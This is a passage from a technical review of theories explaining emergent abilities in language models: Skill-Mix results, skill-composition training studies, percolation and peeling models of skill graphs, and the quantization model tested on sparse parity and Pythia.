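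The theory's main limitation for the debate about emergence is that its smoothness comes from the scaling law, which describes average loss over all text. Arora and Goyal say they can't predict how fast loss falls within a cluster such as mathematics. If loss on arithmetic fell abruptly while the average barely moved, an abrupt gain in arithmetic would be consistent with their theorem. The theory therefore shows that combining skills needn't itself cause a jump, but not that abilities always develop gradually.

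The guarantees also apply only to text like the training text, and even on such text the model may never learn some skills. The theory doesn't explain what happens inside the network when it combines two skills. Arora and Goyal add that some unknown mechanism could make real models improve faster than the theory's lower bounds.

### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test for chatbots called *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills described on Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and simple physical reasoning, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. The test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the chatbot must write a text on that topic that uses all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. When GPT-4 had to show self-serving bias, among other skills, in a text about duelling, its duellist said, "Defeat?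 Only possible due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy." The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write a four-skill answer themselves.

GPT-4 graded each answer out of k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The headline score, the ratio of full marks, gives 1 to an answer that earns every point and 0 to any other, so it is as strict as exact match. Yu and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, the share of the k skills present. It isn't fully continuous, because it drops to 0 if the answer fails on topic, sense or length. Both scores use the best of three attempts and average over 100 combinations of skills and topic. The table shows full marks first and partial credit second.

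| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% / 37% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 23% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% / 45% | 5% / 37% | 2% / 45% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% / 62% | 2% / 46% | 0% / 44% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% / 75% | 20% / 59% | 8% / 54% | 4% / 51% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% / 96% | 68% / 88% | 52% / 88% | 36% / 86% | 29% / 84% |

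When only full marks count, GPT-4 appears to lose most of its ability as the number of skills rises from two to six, but it loses little under partial credit. The full-marks requirement accounts for most of the difference. If GPT-4 included each of six skills independently 84% of the time, it would include all six in 35% of its answers, and it did so in 29%. The same calculation for five skills gives 47%, compared with an observed 38%. Combining skills may therefore add some difficulty, but much less than the full-marks score suggests.

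The three LLaMA-2 models, which Meta trained on the same data, show the effect of size. On three-skill texts, full marks stay close to zero for all of them, while partial credit rises from 25% to 37% to 46%. The partial scores look more like the slow improvement that Arora and Goyal predict than a sudden gain, although three sizes are too few to rule out a jump between them. A researcher who saw only full marks could conclude that small models can't combine three skills at all and that GPT-4 suddenly can. Yu and colleagues claim that a larger LLaMA-2 model scores better on every measure. Their table has exceptions, such as on three skills, where the 13-billion-parameter model scores 5% and the largest scores 2%, but differences this small could easily be noise.

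Yu and colleagues describe a model's limit as the number of skills at which its score drops off, and find limits of two, three and three for the LLaMA-2 models. The theory's doubling rule doesn't apply directly, because the largest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest but was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, the largest model's excess loss would be about 30% lower than the smallest's, which should raise a limit of two skills to about three. The results fit this prediction, but a limit measured in whole skills is a very coarse test. Size also isn't enough on its own, since Falcon-180B-Chat, a larger model from another developer, got no full marks on three-skill texts.

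Grading adds a lot of uncertainty. LLaMA-2 70B gave full marks to 90% of its own two-skill texts, while GPT-4 gave them to 28%. When five language researchers graded a small sample, they disagreed with one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's grades. In addition, Skill-Mix tests writing, whereas Arora and Goyal's theory covers only comprehension.

Yu and colleagues then made the test harder by deducting points when an answer named the skill it was meant to show, and by removing the 17 skills that appeared most often in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The share of GPT-4's answers that earned full marks fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six. The theory predicts that rarer skills are harder, but removing the common ones lowered GPT-4's scores only on these longer lists, and slightly raised them on lists of two, three and four skills.

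These lower scores form the basis of an argument that GPT-4 was not just repeating its training text. Let p be the average frequency of a skill, q the average frequency of a topic, and L the number of sentences in the corpus. If skills occur independently, a given combination of k skills and a topic should appear on average

p^k · q · L

times. This is also an upper limit on the share of combinations that appear at all. Yu and colleagues estimate p at 0.0144 or less, q at 0.0022 or less, and L at 50 billion or less. The limit is then about 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. Since GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill combinations, more than a third of its successes must have been new combinations.

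The margin for five skills is thin. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. If sets of five occurred together twice as often as independence implies, the training text could have contained every combination GPT-4 got right. GPT-4 may also have trained on far more text than RedPajama contains. The six-skill result is much safer because the success rate was about 80 times the limit. For four skills or fewer, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the argument doesn't apply.

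### Teaching models to combine skills

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra training could make small models better at combining skills without making them larger, in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) two small chatbots on about 14,000 Skill-Mix answers written by GPT-4, none of which combined more than three skills. The table shows the share of LLaMA-2 13B's answers that earned full marks on literary and rhetorical skills, under a strict version of the test.

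| Fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| One, two or three skills | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

Practice with single skills made LLaMA-2 much better at them but didn't help it combine them. If the skills were independent, its 87% success rate with one skill would predict about 76% with two, but it managed 15%. Part of the gap may come from the length limit, since a two-skill answer also has to fit into one sentence. The same practice did help the other chatbot, Mistral 7B, which rose from 18% to 43% on two skills. But the LLaMA-2 result shows that competence with separate skills is not always enough to combine them. Arora and Goyal's theory can't represent this case because every text in it already combines several skills.

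The model never trained on four-skill texts, yet its partial-credit score on them rose from 33% to 64%, a much larger gain than under full marks. Zhao and colleagues also tested skills from other categories, such as logic and theory of mind, which the model had practised only one at a time. Full marks on three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to combine skills. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, in which the training texts limit how many skills a model can combine.

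Another comparison supports the prediction about complex text. LLaMA-2 learned more from 8,000 texts that included some three-skill examples than from about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. When tested on combining three skills from the full list, it earned full marks 30% of the time after training on the first set and 17% after the second. Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds, but grading the results again with Claude 3 Opus confirmed the overall pattern.

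Later studies mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. They also use stricter forms of combination, in which each step's output is the next step's input. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models simple functions that transform text strings, then rewarded them for applying one function to the result of another. They report that this let models acquire new skills by composing old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same functions and found that reinforcement learning after supervised training (training on worked examples) improved accuracy at several depths of nesting. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs and found that training on them also helped with problems joined in threes.

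These studies trained models on combinations of skills, and training on the parts alone has given weaker results. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on data-structure tasks, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. One group of models practised single operations and another practised sequences, for the same number of training steps. The models that practised sequences improved at both, while those that practised single operations improved little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The gap was widest on a task that merges results from separate branches. Every model did the individual steps almost perfectly, but the scores of those trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

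*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but they almost always failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, a model trained to write simulation programs could combine skills without having practised the combinations. The study attributes this to code, where a program can often join existing modules without a new reasoning step. Transfer to combined tasks therefore seems to depend on how the skills have to fit together, which a graph of skills and texts doesn't represent. The order of the skills may matter too. A 2026 paper that Arora co-wrote introduces a measure of how difficult it is for models to switch from one skill to another, and the measure depends on the direction of the switch, according to arxiviq's newsletter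 summary, *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*.

Reinforcement learning may also need some combined examples to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples and then practised chains of three to five algebra problems. When the worked examples included two-part chains, practice greatly improved performance on the longer chains. Without the two-part chains, practice brought no improvement, although the models could already solve each part. The study notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

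*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a reason. On tasks that apply four string functions in a row, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Supervised training on combined examples first raised accuracy to between 40% and 48%, depending on the functions. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61% with half the total training budget. Without the supervised stage, the model almost never produces a correct answer, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. In such cases, all-or-nothing scoring affects the model's ability itself. If training rewards only fully correct answers, a model that gets most of the steps right may learn as little as one that gets none, and its ability may then rise quickly once it starts getting whole answers right.

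## How a network of skills can produce a threshold

In Arora and Goyal's theory, the random graph only spreads a model's mistakes across skills, and improvement is gradual. In threshold skill-graph models, by contrast, the skills a language model can combine depend on which skills are connected by a chain of links. As a random graph gains links, long chains go from very rare to very common within a narrow range of link counts, and these theories treat that change as the source of emergent abilities.

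### Giant components

A simple example starts with 1,000 unconnected skills and adds links between random pairs, one at a time. A component is a group of skills that are all connected to one another, directly or through other skills. After the first hundred links, most skills are still unconnected and nearly all the components are tiny.

How far a search can spread through the network depends on c, the average number of links per skill. Suppose the search starts from one skill and follows its links, and each skill it reaches leads to c new ones on average. If c is 0.5, the search is expected to reach 0.5 new skills in the first step, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, so it soon stops. If c is 2, the expected numbers are 2, 4 and 8, and the search may continue until it has covered much of the graph.

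The critical value is therefore c = 1. When c is below 1, even the largest component of a large graph contains a negligible share of the skills. Once c exceeds 1, a single giant component contains a fixed share of them, and every other component stays small. Physicists call this kind of transition percolation, after the flow of liquid through a porous material.

The size of the giant component follows from a short argument. Let γ be the share of skills inside it. A skill is outside if none of its links leads in. On average cγ of its links do, and in a random graph the chance of having none is then exp(−cγ), so

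γ = 1 − exp(−cγ)

For c up to 1, the only solution is γ = 0. At c = 3, γ is 0.94. With 1,000 skills, c = 1 requires 500 links and c = 3 requires 1,500, out of 499,500 possible pairs. Raising the share of directly linked pairs from 0.1% to 0.3% is therefore enough to connect 88% of all pairs through some chain. If a chain were all that a model needed to combine two skills, a small increase in what it was trained on would greatly increase what it could do.

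### Learning skills from texts

Before a model can combine skills, it has to learn them. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) describes an idealised learner that reads its training texts over and over. It can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill the text requires. Suppose one text requires only pronouns, a second requires pronouns and irony, and a third requires algebra and geometry. The learner gets pronouns from the first text, which leaves irony as the only unknown in the second. It never learns algebra or geometry, because neither appears without the other. This process is called peeling, and engineers also use it to recover lost symbols in error-correcting codes.

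Let k be the average number of skills per text, R the number of training texts divided by the number of skills, and u the share of skills the learner never acquires. A text teaches a given skill if the learner knows all the others in it, which has probability exp(−ku). An average skill appears in kR texts and stays unknown if none of them teaches it, so

u = exp(−kR · exp(−ku))

The equation has u on both sides because each skill the learner acquires makes others easier to acquire. This feedback can produce a real jump. Liao and colleagues put the critical values of R at about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 for texts with an average of three, four and five skills. Solving the equation gives slightly more precise values and the size of each jump.

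| Skills per text (k) | Critical ratio of texts to skills (R) | Skills learned just below it | Skills learned just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% | almost 100% |

The share of skills learned is already a fine-grained measure, so the choice of score doesn't cause these jumps. They do depend on the texts, because the equation has a break only if k is above about 2.7. With simpler texts, the learner improves without a jump. So a theory in which the learner either has a skill or lacks it doesn't automatically predict a sudden gain.

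The thresholds also depend on the learner. A learner that can pick up two new skills from the same text has a threshold of roughly 0.5 for texts with four skills and 0.6 for texts with five, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 for the simpler learner. Neither learner can partly know a skill, whereas a neural network can gradually raise the probability it gives to a right answer.

This theory is hard to apply to emergent abilities, mainly because its transition depends on R, the ratio of texts to skills, and the theory does not include the learner's size. All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text, so R was the same for each, and the theory doesn't explain why only the largest should add well. It would need a further assumption, such as that larger models can learn more new skills from each text.

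Liao and colleagues then link any two learned skills that appear in the same training text. A giant component of learned skills exists if

k² · R · (share of skills learned) > 1

When texts require five skills on average, the giant component appears at the same point that the learner acquires most skills. When they require only one, the giant component forms at R of about 1.5, after the learner has already learned about 65% of the skills. Simple texts are easy to learn from but rarely show two skills together. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that training LLaMA-2 on skills separately made it much better at single skills but no better at combining them.

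The theory also covers fine-tuning. If specialised skills require basic ones, each group has its own threshold. In an example where basic and specialised texts both require three skills on average, a learner with too few basic texts fails on most specialised texts, however many it has.

### Linking skills that occur together

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) object that a threshold in the text-to-skill ratio doesn't match Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, which compares smaller models with larger ones. They account for model size by adding a layer of concepts below skills. A model learns concepts from texts by peeling, and can hold a number of them proportional to its parameter count. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model can hold more concepts but has fewer texts to learn them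 from. Nayak and Varshney prove that the best compromise is to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, the rule DeepMind had found by experiment with Chinchilla.

Skills come in levels. A model acquires a skill once it has learned at least one of the skill's concepts and all the prerequisite skills on the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked when enough different pairs of their concepts have appeared together in texts and the model has the prerequisites for both. The number of pairs required rises with the level. In the worked example, which has 100 levels of 1,000 skills, it goes from about 1 at the bottom to about 1,100 at the top.

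The theory then assumes that composition is transitive. If some training texts combine irony with metaphor and others combine metaphor with algebra, the model can combine irony with algebra, even though no training text combines them. The same holds for chains of any length. The model succeeds at a task that needs m skills from one level if chains connect all of them, which is certain if all m are in the giant component. Accuracy is therefore at least γ^m. The table shows this for a task that needs five skills.

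| Average links per skill (c) | Share of skills in the giant component (γ) | Accuracy on a five-skill task (γ⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The giant component's share γ rises continuously from zero, at first as about 2(c − 1), so only the slope changes abruptly at the critical point. Even that change is hard to see in accuracy on a five-skill task, which is still 0.02% when c is 10% past the threshold. Most of the visible improvement comes later, but it is still fast, with accuracy going from 1% to 80% while c rises by a factor of only 2.6. The threshold is also blurred in a graph of 1,000 skills, because the largest component already has on the order of 100 members at c = 1.

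This differs from peeling, where the share of skills learned jumps from one value to another. The near-vertical steps in Nayak and Varshney's plots therefore can't come from the giant component alone. They also require c to rise quickly with model size, which it does for two reasons. First, a link requires a minimum number of co-occurrences. By their formula, a link is very unlikely while the expected number is well below that minimum and very likely once it is well above. Second, skills have prerequisites on the level below, so a level can't connect properly until the one below it is nearly complete. If each skill has five prerequisites and the giant component on the level below contains 80% of that level's skills, the chance of a link is only about 11% of what it would otherwise be (0.8¹⁰).

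Real tasks probably mix skills from several levels, which makes the accuracy curve an average of many steps. In one example, the tasks need between two and seven skills, mostly from levels near the middle, and the steps merge into a smooth rise. In another, the skills cluster around levels 20, 60 and 95, and accuracy rises in stages with plateaus between them. Nayak and Varshney suggest that a plateau in a real model's scores could mean another rise is coming.

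The theory is hard to refute from benchmark curves because a suitable mixture of steps can reproduce almost any curve that never falls, and nobody knows the right mixture for a real benchmark. A plateau might come before another rise, or it might mean that the remaining questions have wrong answer keys.

Transitivity is a much stronger assumption than it sounds. In a random graph of 1,000 skills with c = 3, two connected skills are typically six or seven links apart. The theory treats such a pair as fully usable, even though the model was trained only on combinations of each skill with its neighbours in the chain. Nayak and Varshney assert transitivity without deriving it. The fine-tuning results in the previous section are mixed. Zhao and colleagues' results point more to a general ability to combine skills than to a chain of particular pairs, while the failures in *OMEGA* suggest that even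 two well-learned skills may not combine.

Nayak and Varshney also reply to the metric account. They accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument but describe their own view as more optimistic. They argue that behind any score is an abstract quantity, such as the ability to compose several skills, that goes through a true phase transition when a model exceeds a certain size. They may be right, but in their paper the quantity exists only in the theory. Their reply would be much more convincing if someone had measured this quantity in a trained model and found that it stayed at zero until some critical size.

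### An artificial language with a known graph

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested a similar theory on a language they had designed, so they knew every link in it. Its sentences have the structure of "tall man slowly walked to small library", although the words are arbitrary labels such as "subj5". A grammar fixes the word order, and further rules determine which of 900 entities can go with which of 18,000 properties, just as a man can walk but a telephone can't. Entities and properties fall into ten classes, and every property in a class is valid for every entity in it. The training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of its valid properties, but a network that learns the classes can infer the rest.

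The researchers trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind GPT-3, on newly generated sentences at every step. Most of the training was on writing sentences, and the rest was split between unscrambling shuffled sentences and building sentences around given words.

The network learned in stages, starting with the grammar. After about 1,000 steps, its success at matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects rose quickly from nearly zero to nearly perfect. Its success at matching entities with descriptive properties stayed slightly above 10%, the chance level with ten classes, until roughly 10,000 steps, then eventually rose to 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorised pairs could account for a score of about 15%, or 20% at best, so the network must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

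They explain the late climb by percolation. Each sentence that describes an entity links it to a property. If "man" and "lawyer" have both appeared with "tall", and "lawyer" has also appeared with "stoic", a chain leads from "man" to "stoic". For a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, a giant component forms when the number of links reaches about

√(entities × properties)

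The threshold here is about 4,000 links out of 16.2 million possible pairs. Since training adds links at a steady rate, the number of training steps before performance climbs should grow with the square root of the number of properties.

To check this, Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 and averaged the results over three random seeds. They then divided the training time by the square root of the number of properties. If the prediction is right, the climb should start at the same rescaled time for every version of the language. It did for descriptive matching and for the average probability the network gave to a valid property. As they had expected, the timing of grammar and verb matching didn't depend on the number of descriptive properties.

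Unscrambling did not follow the prediction. The point at which the network began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so the largest version of the language delayed that point by a factor of more than four instead of the predicted 1.6. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to about 2, while the exponent for descriptive matching stayed at 0.5. They cannot explain this, but suspect that unscrambling also depends on other mechanisms the network has to learn.

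Some of the measures were all-or-nothing, such as whether an unscrambled sentence was exactly right. But continuous measures, including the loss and the probability of a valid property, also changed course at the transitions, and partial credit for each correctly placed word showed sudden changes too, so the metric account can't explain all of these results. Percolation is supposed to explain a bend followed by a slow climb, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. It doesn't cover the fastest change, which was in verb matching and came much earlier. All of the changes took place during the training of single networks, so the experiment doesn't show that larger networks would have abilities that smaller ones lack.

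The timing is another problem. About a quarter of the sentences describe a property, and each training step uses 128 sentences, so the network would have seen 4,000 pairs after around 130 steps. The climb took nearly 80 times as many steps to begin. This gap doesn't refute the theory, which predicts only how the delay grows with the number of properties, but it needs an explanation. The network may have to see a pair more than once to remember it, or it may be able to follow only short chains. Lubana and colleagues note that the match with percolation is exact only for chains of unlimited length.

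Either explanation would also change the predicted exponent, to about 3/4 if a pair counted only from its second appearance and to about 2/3 if the network could follow chains of no more than three links. Between 14,800 and 38,800 properties, exponents of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 predict delays by factors of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1. Three runs per setting may not be enough to distinguish these, and a wider range of property counts would be a stronger test. The researchers also could not practically measure the largest cluster in the network's knowledge, which is the quantity the theory describes, so they used substitutes that they expected to track it.

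### Testing the theory on real language models

No one can write down such a graph for English. Liao and colleagues call the skills behind English texts latent and difficult to characterise. Nayak and Varshney have to choose values for quantities that nobody has measured. For their comparison with Chinchilla, they assume one concept for every 200,000 parameters. They also assume that each text is 800,000 tokens long, about the length of *War and Peace*, and involves six concepts on average. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) applies percolation theory to finding faults in computer systems, where the graph is easier to write down because it can simply record which software services call one another.

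A rough count for common language skills suggests that the graph would cross its threshold very early in training, which is a problem for the threshold models. Yu and colleagues estimated for Skill-Mix that an average skill on their list appears in at most 1.44% of sentences. At that rate, and if skills occur independently, a sentence contains on average about one of the 5,050 possible pairs of their 101 skills. The graph needs about 50 links to reach the threshold, c = 1, so it would get there after about 50 sentences. If skills were ten times rarer, it would take about 5,000. Even if each link required 1,100 co-occurrences, the highest number in Nayak and Varshney's example, roughly five million sentences would be enough at the 1.44% rate. Yu and colleagues put the size of a training corpus at up to 50 billion sentences.

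A shortage of links therefore can't explain why a small model trained on a large corpus fails to combine metaphor with red herring. A threshold theory has to be about much rarer skills, or about links that form inside the model long after the training texts have supplied them. In the second case, researchers would need a way to find the links inside the network, not just count pairs in the training data.

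Later work with percolation has mostly addressed other questions. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, models a network's training data as a random lattice and uses percolation theory to classify the features the network learns. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) proposes using percolation to generate artificial data for research on how networks work internally. Both papers concern what a network represents, and neither predicts when a language model will gain an ability.

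Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for the structures behind emergent abilities in Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They would start with abilities that resemble their artificial task, in which a model learns facts and then has to combine them in new ways. A researcher could pick a set of entities and properties, count how often the training text mentions them together, and check whether the model starts to accept unseen pairs at the predicted point. This wouldn't require a complete list of skills.

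Such a test would have to rule out memorisation. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, claims of sharp improvement assume that the tested abilities are new and general and don't depend on memorised data or other shortcuts, but nobody has conclusively verified this. Liao and colleagues' theory can also be tested by checking when different abilities appear. When texts mix several classes of skill, their equations link the classes, so all of them should pass their thresholds at the same time. Abilities that draw on the same texts should therefore appear together, and it would count against the theory if they appeared at widely different points.

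The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on texts that contain each skill equally often, and vary only the number of links, meaning pairs of skills that ever appear together. If success depends on chains of links, it should stay near its starting level on unseen pairs until c passes 1 and then climb, and pairs a few links apart should improve before distant ones. If success instead grew steadily from the first few links, or didn't depend on which pairs the model had seen, the giant component would not be the explanation.

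## How discrete skills can hide inside a smooth loss curve

A network could also gain skills abruptly without any links between them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta after Max Planck's units of energy. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain how the average loss can fall regularly while particular abilities seem to arrive all at once.

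Their theory assumes that predicting text depends on a very large number of quanta, and that some are useful much more often than others, with frequencies that follow a power law. It also assumes that well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a better network has learned more of them.

### From many small steps to a power law

Let k be a quantum's position on the list, starting from the most common. The share of tokens that depend on quantum k is

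p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant α, which is greater than zero, sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_n+1 + p_n+2 + …)

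The bracket adds up the quanta that the network still lacks. Replacing this sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The first term is unavoidable loss, and the excess loss is a power law in n. The table shows an example with α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, in which the most common quantum covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%.

| Quanta learned (n) | Average loss | Drop from learning one more | Drop as a share of the loss |
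|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

After the first few quanta, the steps are too small to see, so the curve looks smooth. But on the tokens that depend on quantum 101, the loss drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. The average hardly changes because those tokens make up only 0.006% of the text. The result doesn't require a and b to be the same for every quantum. For example, the curve is still close to a power law if mistakes on rare tokens add more to the loss.

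Michaud and colleagues bring in model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^−α. Unlike the peeling theory of Liao and colleagues, this theory can therefore explain why a larger model gains a skill when all the models train on the same text.

For training data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network needs at least τ examples to learn a quantum. About D·p_k of the D training examples use quantum k, so the network learns the quanta in order of frequency, down to the one where D·p_k = τ. The number of quanta learned, n, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Training steps give the same exponent if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

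The theory therefore predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for size. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent for size is 0.34, so the predicted exponent for data is 0.34/1.34, or 0.25. The formula's actual exponent for data is 0.28. Michaud and colleagues compared such pairs from many published studies and judged the numbers too messy to show whether the prediction holds. The power law itself is weak evidence for quanta, because other theories also produce one. Michaud and colleagues cite a derivation by Sharma and Kaplan that relies on the number of dimensions in the data, without any discrete skills.

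### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. It has 500 subtasks, each with its own three positions in a string of 100 random bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. A separate part of the input shows which subtask applies. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask comes up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

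They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell roughly as a power law with network size, training steps and the number of training examples. On each subtask, though, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the common subtasks generally dropped first. These drops appeared in the cross-entropy loss, so they were not caused by the choice of score.

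The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45. One reason is that the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. A subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, which by itself would raise the exponent to about 0.35. The small number of subtasks may explain some of the remaining gap, because the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500, whereas the theory assumes infinitely many.

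The experiment shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth power law in a real network, but not that language works this way. The subtasks are separate by design, and parity is unusually all-or-nothing, because any two of the three bits give no information about the answer.

### The shape of a single skill's curve

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out how fast a network should learn each skill in this task. They measure a skill's strength R, which rises from near zero to a target value S as the network's output on that subtask approaches the right one. In their simplified model, R is the product of two adjustable numbers that stand for the network's two layers. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other, so while both are small, neither changes much. If the two start out equal, then

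dR/dT = 2ηpR(S − R)

where T is training time, η is the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and p is the skill's frequency. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · exp(−2ηpST))

Here R₀ is the strength at the start, and time is measured in units of 1/(2ηpS). If R₀ is a thousandth of the target, the skill's strength takes 4.7 units to reach 10% of the target and another 4.4 to reach 90%. If R₀ is a millionth, the wait grows to 11.6 units, but the climb still takes 4.4. The gain is continuous and looks sudden only in comparison with the wait before it. A rare skill has a longer wait and a slower climb than a common one, because both durations are inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

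Real networks also have to learn which bits matter, whereas the simplified model is given this information. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues measured how a network learned a single skill, then used the results to predict how a network would learn five. The single-skill network learned 22 times more slowly than the simplified model, and needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. With these values, the theory gave good predictions of when each of the five skills would appear as training time, data or network size increased. The timing of skills in a small transformer also followed the predicted power law.

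Even here, all-or-nothing learning is only an approximation. In the version of the theory fitted to the networks, a skill with half the examples it needs reaches 29% of full strength, and one with half the neurons it needs reaches 50%. When examples were scarce, the networks changed more abruptly than the theory predicted, but they took longer than predicted to perfect a skill during training. When neurons were scarce, the networks sometimes learned a rare skill instead of a common one, so results varied from run to run.

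### Single tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back. Across the six smallest models, the average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, or about 17% for each tenfold increase in size. The largest model didn't fit the trend.

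Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, as the theory would suggest. But most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. The simple version of the theory, with one quantum per token and fixed values of a and b, also predicts that the losses will form two separate clusters, one for tokens the model has mastered and one for the rest, but they did not.

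The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, while on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain the difference with terms from genetics. A token is monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and its loss drops when the model acquires that quantum. A polygenic token depends on many quanta that models acquire at different sizes, and each lowers the loss a little.

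This explanation is hard to test because choosing the number of quanta lets it fit a curve of almost any shape. The abrupt curves may also be noise, since the analysis used only one Pythia training run per model size, and among 10 million tokens some will show a sharp drop by chance. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest averaging over several random seeds. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

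### Searching for quanta inside a model

If quanta exist, tokens that depend on the same quantum should use the same parts of the network. To find such tokens, Michaud and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on each token, which lists how much a slight change to each parameter would change the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Because the method requires a lot of computation, they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to 10,000 tokens that this model predicted with near certainty.

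Many of the 400 groups had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, with different numbers each time. Most groups involved a single token, but the contexts were usually similar too. In a second model trained on children's stories, one group consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day" and "A few moments later".

Michaud and colleagues used the sizes of the groups as a rough check on the theory. A loss exponent of 0.083 implies that group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They count this as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But on the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. The expected value is also uncertain, since 0.083 describes the whole loss and the derivation is about excess loss. Chinchilla's exponent for excess loss would imply −1.34,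 which is also within 0.2 of the measurement.

The groups don't show that the model learned anything abruptly, whatever their sizes. They come from one trained network at one moment, and a skill that grew gradually could also produce a group of similar gradients.

### Later work on discrete skills

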